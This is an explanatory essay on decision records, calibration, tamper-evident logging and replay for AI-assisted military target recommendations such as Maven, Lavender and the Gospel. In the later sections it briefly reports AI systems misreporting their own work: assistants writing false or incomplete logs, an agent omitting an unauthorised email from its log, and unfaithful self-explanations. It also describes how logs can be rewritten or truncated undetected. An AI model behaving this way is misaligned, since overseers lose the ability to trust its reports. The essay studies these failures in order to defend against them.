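# Recordkeeping and traceability rules for AI target recommendations

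## What is an algorithmic target recommendation, and who acts on it?

An algorithmic target recommendation is a software output that proposes a person, object or place as a target, or ranks it against others, for a human to decide on. It can be a box around a vehicle in drone video, a name with a number beside it, or a building near the top of a list. Armed forces get these outputs from decision-support systems, which gather and analyse data and make recommendations but do not release weapons themselves. Anyone who checks, approves, changes or rejects a recommendation is a reviewer, whether a junior imagery analyst or a four-star commander.

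Militaries have used computers in targeting for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes older tools that followed fixed rules, such as a formula that gives an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and the path from input to output is often hard to follow. An investigator can reread a formula years later, but can find out what a learned model did with a particular drone feed only if someone kept both the feed and the exact model. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), some of the bills that US senators introduced in May and June 2026 would require the armed forces to retain records of targeting decisions or to document high-consequence uses of AI.

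### One target, from sensor to damage assessment

Suppose an adversary may be keeping missiles in a warehouse at the edge of a town. US doctrine is a convenient guide to how a military would handle this possible target, because the United States publishes more about its targeting procedure than most countries. *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018; reissued 2024) divides the work into six phases: setting objectives, developing targets, analysing the available weapons, the commander's decision, execution and assessment. The phases can overlap and repeat, and practice under pressure may be less orderly than the doctrine.

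**Data collection.** The commander first issues guidance on objectives and priorities, and the staff write a plan for gathering intelligence. Satellites, drones and intercepted communications then supply data, which software puts on a single map. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, said in March 2026 that staff without such tools had spent about 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, quotes his remark. The records from this step are the guidance, the collection plan, imagery and intelligence reports.

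**Detection.** A computer-vision model, a program trained to recognise objects in images, may now pick out trucks at the warehouse's loading bay. In Maven, the detection appears inside a yellow box on the user's screen, and a human analyst, who is the first reviewer, remains responsible for confirming the label. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its score fell to 30 percent in snow. Current models are probably much better, but nobody outside the military can check by how much. Staff are supposed to open a file once they have identified a potential target, so a detection that an analyst dismisses may leave no trace except in the software's own logs, if it keeps any.

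**Nomination.** If the trucks look suspicious, someone nominates the warehouse for development as a target and starts an electronic target folder. Software can help at this stage by ranking candidates or by searching thousands of earlier detections for a pattern that suggests regular deliveries. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) sorts the folder's contents under eight headings, among them a summary, supporting materials, objectives and guidance, and nearby or associated sites. Drone video and other raw reporting that the central intelligence database cannot hold must also go into the folder, so that the record includes all the intelligence behind the target. None of the eight headings is for a model's output.

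**Checks by analysts and lawyers.** Intelligence agencies may vet the target by checking that the warehouse does what the folder claims. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs advise against using it for every target because it would overload the agencies. A board or similar body then validates the target, confirming that it fits the commander's guidance and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A military lawyer advises on this step. Staff also consult the no-strike list, which holds protected places such as hospitals and schools. Trained personnel estimate the harm to civilians that each proposed weapon would cause, and software has begun to assist them. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a Palantir application, used by the US Air Force, whose AI tools can scan news reports, aid workers' documents and similar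 material for signs of civilians. These checks produce list entries, damage estimates and any restrictions on the strike, which staff should note in the folder.

**Approval.** The commander receives a draft list of targets in order of priority and approves it, rejects it or approves it with changes. One signature can therefore cover many targets, and the commander may have seen only a summary of the case for the warehouse. If expected civilian harm exceeds set limits, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Maven can also propose and rank aircraft or other means for the strike by comparing time, distance and fuel. That ranking concerns how to attack, so it is not a target recommendation, though both appear in the same interface and the user can order the strike from there. The main documents from this step are the approved list and the tasking orders to units.

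**Strike and damage assessment.** The unit plans the mission, briefs the crew from a target package and attacks. Its intelligence staff then review video from the weapon system, estimate the damage and help complete a mission report. Under the U.S. Air Force instruction *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (June 2026), these assessments inform later targeting and, where required, investigations of the strike.

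Targets that appear without warning go through a faster process, which the Joint Chiefs call dynamic targeting and divide into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. Staff still have to establish that the target is lawful, but they may know less about it before the attack. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete most of these steps with a much shorter approval. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional scenario by the monitoring group Airwars, shows what this might feel like. Software gives a man a score of seven out of ten for likely membership of an enemy force, which is the threshold for classing him as a member. The analyst has three minutes to examine social media posts, phone links and location data, and skips part of the evidence. Airwars is a critic of these systems, and its scenario is not evidence of how often such things happen.

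By the time a weapon hits the warehouse, half a dozen or more people may have acted on the recommendation, each seeing a different part of the case. The usual paperwork records what people thought the warehouse contained and who put it on which list. It does not have to show what the software proposed, how strongly, or what the first analyst did in response. A decision record would include this information. It is the stored account of one recommendation, from the inputs to the human action taken on it.

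### Maven, Lavender and the Gospel

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, whereas with decision support a person still has to act before force is used. The distinction is less clear in practice, since a person who approves every output without examining it adds little to the machine's choice. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution against the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens human judgement, when the software may weaken it.

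Maven Smart System is the best documented example. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, and the data company Palantir has been its main industrial partner since Google withdrew in 2018. The deputy defense secretary ordered in March 2026 that the system become a formal, budgeted acquisition programme, and the Pentagon's AI chief has said that it replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. A Pentagon official put the number of users above 100,000, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson reports in a book that 179 data sources fed the Middle East command's version in 2024, and parts of the CSIS account rely on unpublished Palantir material. It is disputed whether the system spares civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*,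 examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm.

Public knowledge of Lavender comes mostly from reporting. Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, wrote that the Israeli army had used the system to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight and a permissive policy on casualties. The Israeli military rejected this account at the time. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, denied that it was a list of people cleared for attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) accordingly uses the word "reportedly" when describing Israel's use of such tools. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an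 analysis that finds Lavender in breach of humanitarian law. Any such analysis has to rely on reported facts about how the system works, some of which the army contests.

The Israeli military has been more open about the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew). In late 2023 it said that it used the system to produce targets quickly, and that the software gave a recommendation to a human analyst, who made their own identification. That closely fits the definition of a target recommendation. According to journalists, the Gospel marks buildings and structures, while Lavender marks people. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that outsiders without privileged access struggle to establish what role decision-support software played in any particular use of force.

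### The three rules a reviewer must apply

The law of armed conflict places its duties on people and states, whatever the software proposes. Three of its rules bear on every target.

*Distinction* requires attackers to direct force only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. The warehouse is a military objective if it holds missiles, but if the trucks are delivering grain to the town, it is a civilian object and the reviewer must reject the recommendation, however high the model's confidence.

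*Proportionality* forbids an attack that the attacker expects to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose that forty people live in flats against the warehouse wall. Destroying two obsolete rockets would hardly justify killing most of them. The case might be much harder to judge if the attack would destroy missiles about to hit a city. The civilian damage estimate informs this judgement, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff say explicitly that a number alone is not enough to decide whether to strike.

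*Precautions* require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit harm to civilians. A reviewer might ask for new imagery because the last picture is three weeks old, or choose a smaller bomb and strike when the street is empty. Outdated intelligence is a hazard, and commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about it before the 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran.

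Lawyers assess these judgements by what the reviewer knew, or could reasonably have found out, at the time. What the strike actually hit is relevant evidence, but it does not establish what the reviewer knew or could have found out beforehand.

### Iran in 2026, and the limits of memory

The American campaign in Iran gives an idea of how many such judgements a military may now have to make. According to CSIS, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before the system existed. Just Security refers to more than 1,000 targets selected in that time, which is a slightly different claim.

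In a sworn declaration filed in June 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a court that US forces had deployed "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" within 96 hours. Press accounts differ on which software he credited. Air Force Times linked the strikes to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, while eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*, despite its title, quotes a sentence in which Maven "enabled" them. Stanley praised the efficiency that Grok had made possible but did not explain how operators had used it. The government was using the declaration to oppose a lawsuit that threatened the power supply of xAI's data centres, so it had a reason to stress how useful Grok was.

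Over a longer period, Airwars counted 17,000 targets in 40 days of American and Israeli strikes, or about 425 a day. None of these figures proves that AI caused this pace, though US commanders have said that AI tools let them act faster.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Reviewers may have had longer than that for each target, because commands keep databases of targets for possible wars and may have validated many of these long before. If one reviewer had spent ten minutes on each target, the work would have taken 167 hours, or about fourteen people on twelve-hour shifts, not counting a lawyer's review or a second opinion.

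Memory is a poor record of these decisions. A reviewer who has confirmed two hundred similar boxes in a week will not reliably recall one of them a year later. The gap is longer for targets validated in advance, since the analyst who approved one may have changed posts before the war began. There may also be fewer people to ask. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had drawn on more than 2,000 people. An inquiry also needs some information that no one involved ever knew. The analyst saw a yellow box but not the thousands of data points behind it, and probably did not know which version of the model had drawn it.

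Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. Written records could add to that appearance if the file for each target contained only a form and an approval. The value of a record therefore depends on whether someone can use it to question the decision.

The terms traceability and auditability recur in the proposals for military AI. Traceability is the ability to follow a decision back to the data, software and people that produced it. For the warehouse, that means tracing the commander's approval back to the analyst who confirmed the trucks, and then to the video and the model that labelled them. Auditability is the ability of someone outside the decision to check it against the records. A military could have traceability without auditability if it kept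 a complete log on a classified network that no independent investigator is allowed to open. It could also give an inspector every approval form it holds, but the decision would still be untraceable if nobody had saved the video.

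## What would the record of one recommendation contain?

The bills before the US Senate do not specify most of what a decision record must contain. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require logs sufficient for investigations and for after-action review, in which a military examines its own operation to learn from it, but does not list the fields to record. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* lists target selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions.

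Engineers have gone into more detail, mostly for civilian systems. In *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, Solozobov (2026) proposes a format that stores each automated decision as one structured record. He surveyed 25 or more existing formats, and none covered all four of the model, the rules around it, the links to other systems and the human part. Solozobov, an independent researcher, assessed the format only on paper, so it is unproven, but much of it would carry over to targeting.

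### An invented building

Suppose software flags a two-storey building at the edge of a town as a weapons workshop. The confidence score is 0.87, above the 0.80 threshold for showing a building to reviewers, and is based on an image that is nine months old. An analyst approves the recommendation after 42 seconds, without opening an image from the previous week, and aircraft destroy the building the next night.

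A thin record of this might read "Building 4471, Tuesday 14:06, approved". A full one might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the building | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Detector 5.2, ranking model 3.1; threshold 0.80, down from 0.90 eight days earlier | Which software produced the output, and had anyone just changed it? |
| Inputs and dates | Satellite image, nine months old; two intelligence reports, seven months old | What was the evidence, and was it still current? |
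| Prompt or query | "Weapons production or storage, northern district" | What did the user ask the software to find? |
| Output and confidence score | "Weapons workshop", 0.87; next label "repair garage", 0.09 | What did the software propose, and how strongly? |
| Screen | Red outline, the word "HIGH", the old image without its date; newer image behind a tab | What could the reviewer have noticed? |
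| Reviewers | Analyst 118, authorised to confirm buildings; separate entries for the lawyer and the commander | Who checked the target, and with what authority? |
| Time and sources | 42 seconds; old image open; last week's image available but unopened | What did the check consist of? |
| Action and reason | Approved; "matches known pattern", from a menu | Why did the reviewer agree? |
| Strike and result | Mission number; building destroyed; no sign of weapons; residents among the dead | Was the recommendation right, and what followed from it? |

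The thin record is accurate, but its wording would be the same if the analyst had spent twenty minutes comparing four recent images and called a colleague who knew the town.

An investigator with the full record would learn that eight days earlier, when the threshold was 0.90, the building would not have reached the analyst. The investigator would also learn that the screen gave no date for the old image and that the analyst could have opened the newer one with one click. These facts concern whoever lowered the threshold, whoever designed the screen, and the analyst. With the thin record, an inquiry would probably examine only the analyst's actions.

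*Brain API* (2026) describes a comparable test on software that controls what AI agents may do. A log with one request and one verdict was enough to answer two of six review questions, while a full decision record was enough to answer all six. The developers wrote the questions and built the fuller record, so its perfect score is less informative than the short log's failures. A reviewer could not tell from the short log what alternatives the system had considered, or check the choice independently.

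### The software and what went into it

A model version is the exact model and settings in use at a given moment. A product name doesn't identify the version, since a supplier may replace the model behind the name several times a year. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot has steered a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which version was live, which prompt templates it used and who had approved it. Finding out often means searching through code logs, configuration files and emails. Under the paper's proposal, an organisation need not keep every minor setting, but should keep enough to tell whether a change in configuration could explain a change in the results.

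A target recommendation may also come from several models in a row. *Data and Decision Traceability for SDA TAP Lab's Prototype Battle Management System* (Pratti, Bagchi and Latif, 2025) describes a US prototype that assesses whether objects in orbit are hostile and recommends a response. It has seven subsystems, and the operator sees only the final recommendation. In the design, each message between algorithms carries its own identifier, the time, a version number, the name of its producer and the identifiers of the messages it drew on. An engineer can then work backwards from a bad recommendation to the step that went wrong. For the invented building, the engineer might find that the detector correctly found vehicles in the yard but the ranking model gave them too much weight. The method works only for algorithms that send their messages through the shared channel, and the developers listed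 connecting all of them as a next step.

Each input needs a source, a collection date and the time the software used it. Solozobov's format includes the age of the oldest input, which would be nine months for the building. But by default the format stores personal data as a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. A hash can confirm that an image produced later is the same one, but nobody can recover the image from it, so a targeting record would have to point to a preserved copy. Since US target folders already have to include raw reporting, the main addition would be a link between each image and the output the software drew from it.

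The prompt matters because some newer detectors search for whatever the user describes in words. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (Lundqvist, Ranario et al., 2026) tested four of them on images of cowpea plants. One detector found almost nothing in real field photographs when prompted with "a flower", but its accuracy rose to about 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1, with "a closed bud". The paper reports that the same object may score 0.78 under one wording and 0.15 under another. Crops are very different from military targets, and a detector with a fixed list of labels has no prompt to record. But where a user can type a query, a score is hard to interpret without it. The query can also bias the result, because a search for weapons workshops may return the buildings that look most like workshops, even in a district that has none.

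### What 0.87 means

A confidence score is a number that the software attaches to an output to express how strongly it supports it. It is tempting to read 0.87 as an 87 percent chance that the building is a weapons workshop. That reading is correct only if the model is calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection, explains the term with a score of 0.8: a detector is calibrated if about 80 percent of its detections at that score are correct. In symbols, for every score *s*,

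P(correct | score = *s*) = *s*.

To check this for the building, a tester could collect 1,000 earlier outputs with scores close to 0.87 and count how many were right. If about 870 were right, the score can serve as a probability for similar cases. If only 600 were, the model is overconfident, and a score of 0.87 means a probability closer to 60 percent.

Raw scores often fail this check. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives an example with vehicle images in which a neural network's scores lay too close to 0 and 1. Object detectors are often poorly calibrated even on images similar to their training data, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). Developers can correct the scores by comparing them with known outcomes, but the correction holds only while conditions resemble those of the test. A new region, another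 season or smoke over a town may undo it. Correcting the scores also does not improve detection. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an experiment on foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the scores, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

The score can also mislead because targets are rarer in the field than in the test. Suppose half the buildings in the developers' test were weapons workshops, and a score of 0.87 there meant an 87 percent chance that a building was a workshop. That is odds of 0.87 to 0.13, or about 6.7 to 1. Because workshops and other buildings were equally common in the test, that ratio comes entirely from the evidence in the image. In a town where one building in fifty is a workshop, the odds are 1 to 49 before anyone looks at the image. The same evidence raises them to 6.7 to 49, which is a chance of about 12 percent.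 This calculation assumes that each kind of building looks the same in both places, which won't be exactly true in practice. The screen would show 0.87 in both places, and an investigator could estimate the difference only if the record contained the area searched and the data behind the calibration.

The record also needs the threshold, which turns the score into an action. Thresholds have to be set separately for each model. In the cowpea study, the best threshold was 0.41 for one detector and 0.10 for another. A common threshold of 0.5 would have kept most of the first detector's findings and removed nearly all of the other's. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) puts the threshold in every record because a reviewer has to reconstruct the policy applied at the time as well as the score. An operator can change the threshold without retraining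 the model, so the list of targets may double while the model's version number stays the same.

A commander who expects a missile attack can reasonably lower the threshold, accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer launchers, if reviewers know about the change and have time for the extra work. The record should therefore name the person who lowered the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 and give the reason.

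### What the reviewer saw and did

Two reviewers may receive the same output and see quite different things. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from a German sensor maker and a research institute, describes a scenario on a submarine in which software cannot determine whether a nearby vessel is civilian or military. The software gives its highest score, 28 percent, to a training ship, which the white paper treats as civilian, and its next highest, 20 percent, to a military patrol boat. The screen shows the officer a warning and the competing scores, and a coloured overlay marks the part of the boat that suggested a warship. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon and orders the submarine to dive out of the fishing boat's way.

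If the screen had shown only the leading label, the officer would not have known how close the other labels were. A log of the model's output would be the same whether or not the screen showed them, so the record needs a screenshot, or the version of the display and the data it used. For the invented building, the screenshot would show "HIGH" beside an undated picture.

The white paper proposes logging all the information the system provides and every user interaction. In another of its scenarios, a warning blinks until the officer clicks on it, and the system logs the click to establish that the officer was aware of the update. But people click on warnings to make them go away, so the log shows only that somebody clicked, not that the officer was aware of the update.

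The time spent has a similar weakness. Forty-two seconds is short for a decision that may kill people, but the analyst may have studied the same building for an hour on Monday. A window left open over lunch could add forty minutes to the recorded time without any review taking place. The list of sources is more informative, provided that it includes what was available as well as what the analyst opened. It would then show whether last week's image went unopened even though it was available in another tab, or because the network was down. Civilian law offers a standard for judging such a list. According to PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189*, the state's 2026 law on automated decisions defines meaningful human review partly as considering the relevant primary evidence and not defaulting to the system's output. Without a record of sources, it would be hard to tell whether the analyst met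 either condition.

Some evidence never passes through the software. In the white paper's scenario of a military camp, the officer also learns things by radio and from other soldiers. The form needs a space for this information, because without it a well-founded approval may look careless.

The record should have a separate entry for each reviewer, listing their role, their level of authority and the material they received, since the lawyer and the commander may never have seen the score. Solozobov replaces names with coded identifiers by default, which would protect analysts from casual exposure but still let an authorised inquiry identify them.

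His format distinguishes approval, rejection, modification, escalation and deferral. It requires a name and a reason when a person overrides the software or when the organisation classes the decision as human. If a military logged an analyst's approval as a machine decision that nobody had overridden, the record could be valid without a name or a reason, and only analysts who disagreed would have to explain themselves. Since the justification for decision support is that a person decides, the military should log every approval as a human decision.

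The last field links the recommendation to the strike. Results arrive hours or months later, so Solozobov adds them as linked records with the same identifier and leaves the original entry unchanged. A damage assessment should record separately whether the weapon destroyed the building and whether the building was a workshop, because a strike can destroy the building even when the recommendation was wrong.

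### Recommendations that people reject

A system that keeps decision records should keep them for rejections as well, including detections that an analyst dismisses at first glance.

Approval records alone don't show how selective an analyst was. An analyst who approved 95 of 97 recommendations last week probably added little by checking them, whereas one who approved 95 of 300 was plainly making choices, but their approval records would be identical. Recording rejections would show the difference. Rejections also supply many of the known errors that developers need to calibrate the scores, and they can help a military show that its reviewers do refuse targets.

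The software may also propose the same place twice. Suppose another analyst rejected the building the Friday before and noted that families had moved in. If the system stores only approvals, neither the analyst on Tuesday nor anyone who investigates the deaths will see that note.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further for autonomous agents, recommending that developers log the plans an agent considered and rejected. The nearest equivalent in targeting is the candidates below the threshold, which no reviewer sees. Keeping all of them in full may be impractical, but a random sample would let a tester see what a different threshold would have done. Even a complete log would omit objects the detector missed, since, as the 2025 review of calibration metrics points out, they have no confidence score. A bus it missed on the road outside would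 appear only in the original image.

One reasonable objection is the cost of storage, but it seems manageable. A thousand records a day at five megabytes each, including screenshots, come to five gigabytes, far less than the drone video that militaries already store. A more serious objection is that a person whom the software wrongly proposed as a target would remain in a military database with that proposal, and a later system might treat the entry as a reason for suspicion. Rules could bar the use of rejected recommendations as intelligence and limit who can open them, but they would need enforcement, especially where the targets are people.

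### "Decision logic" and generated explanations

The phrase "decision logic" suits software that follows written rules. If a rule puts a building on the list when its score is at least 0.80 and it is not on the no-strike list, the record can name the rule, its version and the result of each test. A neural network has no comparable list of steps, since it turns an image into a score through a very large number of calculations with values learned from examples. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, calls tracing a prediction back from the data "functionally impossible" and adds that the steps would make no sense to a person even if someone could list them.

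Solozobov accepts that ordinary logging cannot fill his logic fields for such a model. An organisation can still record the authority under which the output came into use: the approved model, its permitted purpose, the threshold and the people responsible. For targeting, "decision logic" could workably mean these items, the exact rules around the network, and the inputs and model version needed to run the case again. This record would still not explain why the network produced its output. Ojewale and colleagues likewise concede that their audit trails can establish the order of events but not which events caused others.

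Overlays like the one in the submarine scenario only partly explain a model's output. One method covers random parts of the image, runs the model each time and maps where the score changes most. This measures the model's behaviour and can expose an error such as undue reliance on a harpoon, but it does not show why the model associates that shape with warships.

A written explanation in the record may not reflect how the system reached its recommendation. A language model attached to the system might write, much as an analyst would, that the building "is consistent with weapons production because of heavy vehicle traffic and restricted access". According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a model that explains its answer runs a separate computation after the answer exists, and nothing guarantees that this computation draws on whatever produced the answer. In targeting, the explanation may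 be even less connected to the decision if a language model is explaining a score from an image detector. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) distinguishes a faithful explanation, which accurately reflects the decision process, from a plausible one, which merely sounds reasonable. Asking for the explanation together with the answer doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the request can change the answer, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes.

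Such explanations are not worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 language models to make and explain decisions about health, business and ethics. Other models then had to predict what each one would decide in a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The team measured the gain as a share of the improvement still possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

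If accuracy rises from 70 to 76 percent, for instance, the gain is 6 out of a possible 30 points, or 20 percent. The gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent, and a model's own explanations helped more than those other models wrote for it, even stronger ones. But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women. It cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved into the men when the researchers swapped the two groups.

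An investigator who read only the first of those two answers would have gotten a clear but false account of the model's reasoning. None of these tests involved military imagery, so the error rate for target recommendations could be higher or lower. If the reviewer read a generated explanation, it still belongs in the decision record because it may have persuaded them. It should be stored with the screenshot as part of what the reviewer saw.

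## How can a record be protected from alteration, and can the recommendation be reproduced?

After the strike on the invented building, someone with access to the database might want to change the analyst's recorded 42 seconds to 240. Engineers have long had ways to make such a change detectable. Running the software again months later and getting the same "weapons workshop, 0.87" would help confirm what it produced on the day, but that is harder to do.

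### Making changes visible

A record is tamper-evident if someone who checks it can detect a later change, even if nothing prevented the change. The simplest step is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but gives users no command to edit or delete old ones, so a correction becomes a further entry. Without it, a log can lose evidence. In Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents in finance, the test program rewrote its logs for cases in which the decision had varied between runs. The rewritten logs left the tools' results blank, so nobody could later check those decisions against the evidence. Append-only storage still depends on controls over the machine's administrator, who may be able to bypass it.

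A digital signature protects the content of a single record. The analyst's terminal computes it from the record and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed exactly this text. A database administrator who changes 42 to 240 in the record invalidates the signature, but whoever holds the secret key can sign a new version.

A trusted timestamp makes that harder. The command sends the record's hash to an outside service, which adds the time and signs both. The command can then prove that the record existed by that time without showing the service its contents. The timestamp does not prove that the approval took place at the time written in the record.

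Someone could still remove a whole record along with its signature and timestamp. A hash chain makes this detectable by tying each record to the one before it:

h(n) = H(record n, h(n−1))

H is the hash function, h(n) is the hash stored with record n, and the first record uses an agreed starting value. In a toy example, the starting value is 0, and H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of seconds the analyst spent, and keeps the last three digits.

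| Record | Seconds spent | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42, later changed to 240 | 42 | 240 |
| 2 | 310 | 604 | 990 |
| 3 | 95 | 323 | 25 |

Changing one entry in the first record changes all three hashes, even though the second and third records are untouched. The toy function is easy to fool, because 1,042 seconds would also give 42. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same hash.

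Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a recorder of this kind for AI agents and tested it by tampering with a log of 10,000 events. They edited or deleted entries at ten positions, and the chain exposed the change at nine of them but missed the last entry, because no later hash depended on it. They closed this gap by adding a summary hash for every batch of 100 events. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a similar gap: its log did not reveal that entries had been cut off the end, and those are probably the entries a worried operator would want to remove.

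The computing time and storage needed are too small to be an obstacle. The full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to record an event, so a thousand recommendations a day would need about a twentieth of a second and half a megabyte, not counting the recommendations' contents. *AuditWeave* (2026), another prototype, recorded about 44,600 events a second on one processor core.

The summary hash comes from a Merkle tree, which hashes the records in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until one hash is left. To prove that one event belongs to a plain chain of 80 million, the keeper might have to hand over 800 MB of log. With a Merkle tree, Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, did it with 3 KB, because the checker needs only the event and one neighbouring hash at each of about 27 levels. A command could use the same method to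 show an inquiry the record for the building while keeping every other record secret.

### What an intact chain can miss

Whoever controls the entire log can rewrite it. In the toy example, the administrator would replace the stored hashes with 240, 990 and 25, and the chain would pass every check. Only someone who had kept the old final value, 323, would notice the change. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that controls what AI agents may do, acknowledges the same limit for its own log. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this limit by giving their verifier alternative histories that were internally consistent. The verifier detected none of them without an outside copy of the hashes and all of them with one.

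A command should therefore deposit its latest hash with a body it does not control, such as an inspector general or a court registry. The deposit is 32 bytes long and does not disclose the records. Records made since the last deposit can still be altered without detection. At a thousand recommendations a day, with a deposit after every hundred, that period would last about two and a half hours. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a public blockchain, at a projected $2.30 per 100,000 events, so that the parties need not agree in advance on whom to trust. A military would probably prefer the inspector general, because frequent public deposits could reveal how fast it was processing targets. In either case somebody has to compare the log with the deposits, because, as Crosby and Wallach point out, tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log.

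A hash chain also preserves false entries. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, made a coding assistant write false records as it worked. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28. False entries can also be accidental. When Khatchadourian's program could not read a decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default, and the logs do not show which decisions were defaults. A targeting form with "approved" already selected could have the same effect.

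Some events never reach the log. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used coding tool. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, its records lacked requests the model had made, because the tool had refused certain replies and logged neither the reply nor the refusal. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better sealing cannot solve this. If two histories are identical except that in one the agent also sends an unauthorised email and leaves it out of its log, the two logs are the same, so any check that reads only the log must give the same answer for both.

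Comparing a record with a second one kept by someone else can reveal alterations. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger outside the assistant of everything that passed between the assistant and the model, then compared it with the assistant's own record. In a test whose rules they had fixed beforehand, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of 84 unaltered ones. Readers who had only the assistant's record did much worse in a related test, where a panel of people flagged 37 percent of altered records and one of the best AI readers flagged 49 percent.

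A network gateway could log every output that the targeting software sends to a reviewer's screen, and the aircraft's mission computer could log every weapon release. Comparing both logs with the decision records would reveal any strike that had no decision record, even if an officer had passed the target to the pilot by radio.

### Running the recommendation again

Replay means running the stored inputs through the stored model version again to see whether the same output appears. For the building, an investigator would:

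1. check the hashes and signatures, so that the test starts from the original inputs;
2. load the exact model version with its settings and supporting software, if possible on the same type of processor;
3. restore every database the software consulted to its state on Tuesday at 14:06;
4. supply the stored image, reports and query, and reset the random-number generator to its recorded starting point;
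5. compare the new label, score and rank with the stored ones.

A match supports the record's account of what the software produced, but it doesn't show whether the building was a workshop. The investigator can then change one input. If replacing the old image with last week's lowers the score to 0.55, the old image is probably why the analyst was shown the building. This may be the most valuable use of replay, because a log of past events can't show what would have happened otherwise.

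Investigators need to decide in advance what counts as the same result. Khatchadourian examined 2,957 runs of older language models on invented financial cases. In one set-up, the model reached the same decision in all three runs on 84 percent of cases but used the same tools in the same order on only 26 percent. A targeting assistant could likewise make the same recommendation using different evidence.

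The number of runs matters as well. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The chance that *k* independent runs all agree is

0.9^*k* + 0.1^*k*,

which is 73 percent for three runs and 43 percent for eight. One matching replay is therefore weak evidence that the software would always have recommended the building.

Storing the material in good order also helps. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes a test with 44 records from a system that develops financial strategies. An AI auditor could replay all 44 decisions when the files were arranged by stage and linked, but none when the same files were unsorted. The auditor had a limited number of lookups, so a patient person might have done better with the unsorted files.

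### Why the output may differ

The model that made a recommendation may no longer be available, because suppliers change and retire the models they host. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, doesn't promise exact replay of hosted models and treats a repeat of the same prompt a month later as a new experiment. A military that wants replay needs its own copy of every version it uses in operations. A language model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 17 GB, and one with a trillion would need about 2 TB at the same precision. The supplier's reluctance to hand over a copy is likely to be a bigger obstacle than disk space.

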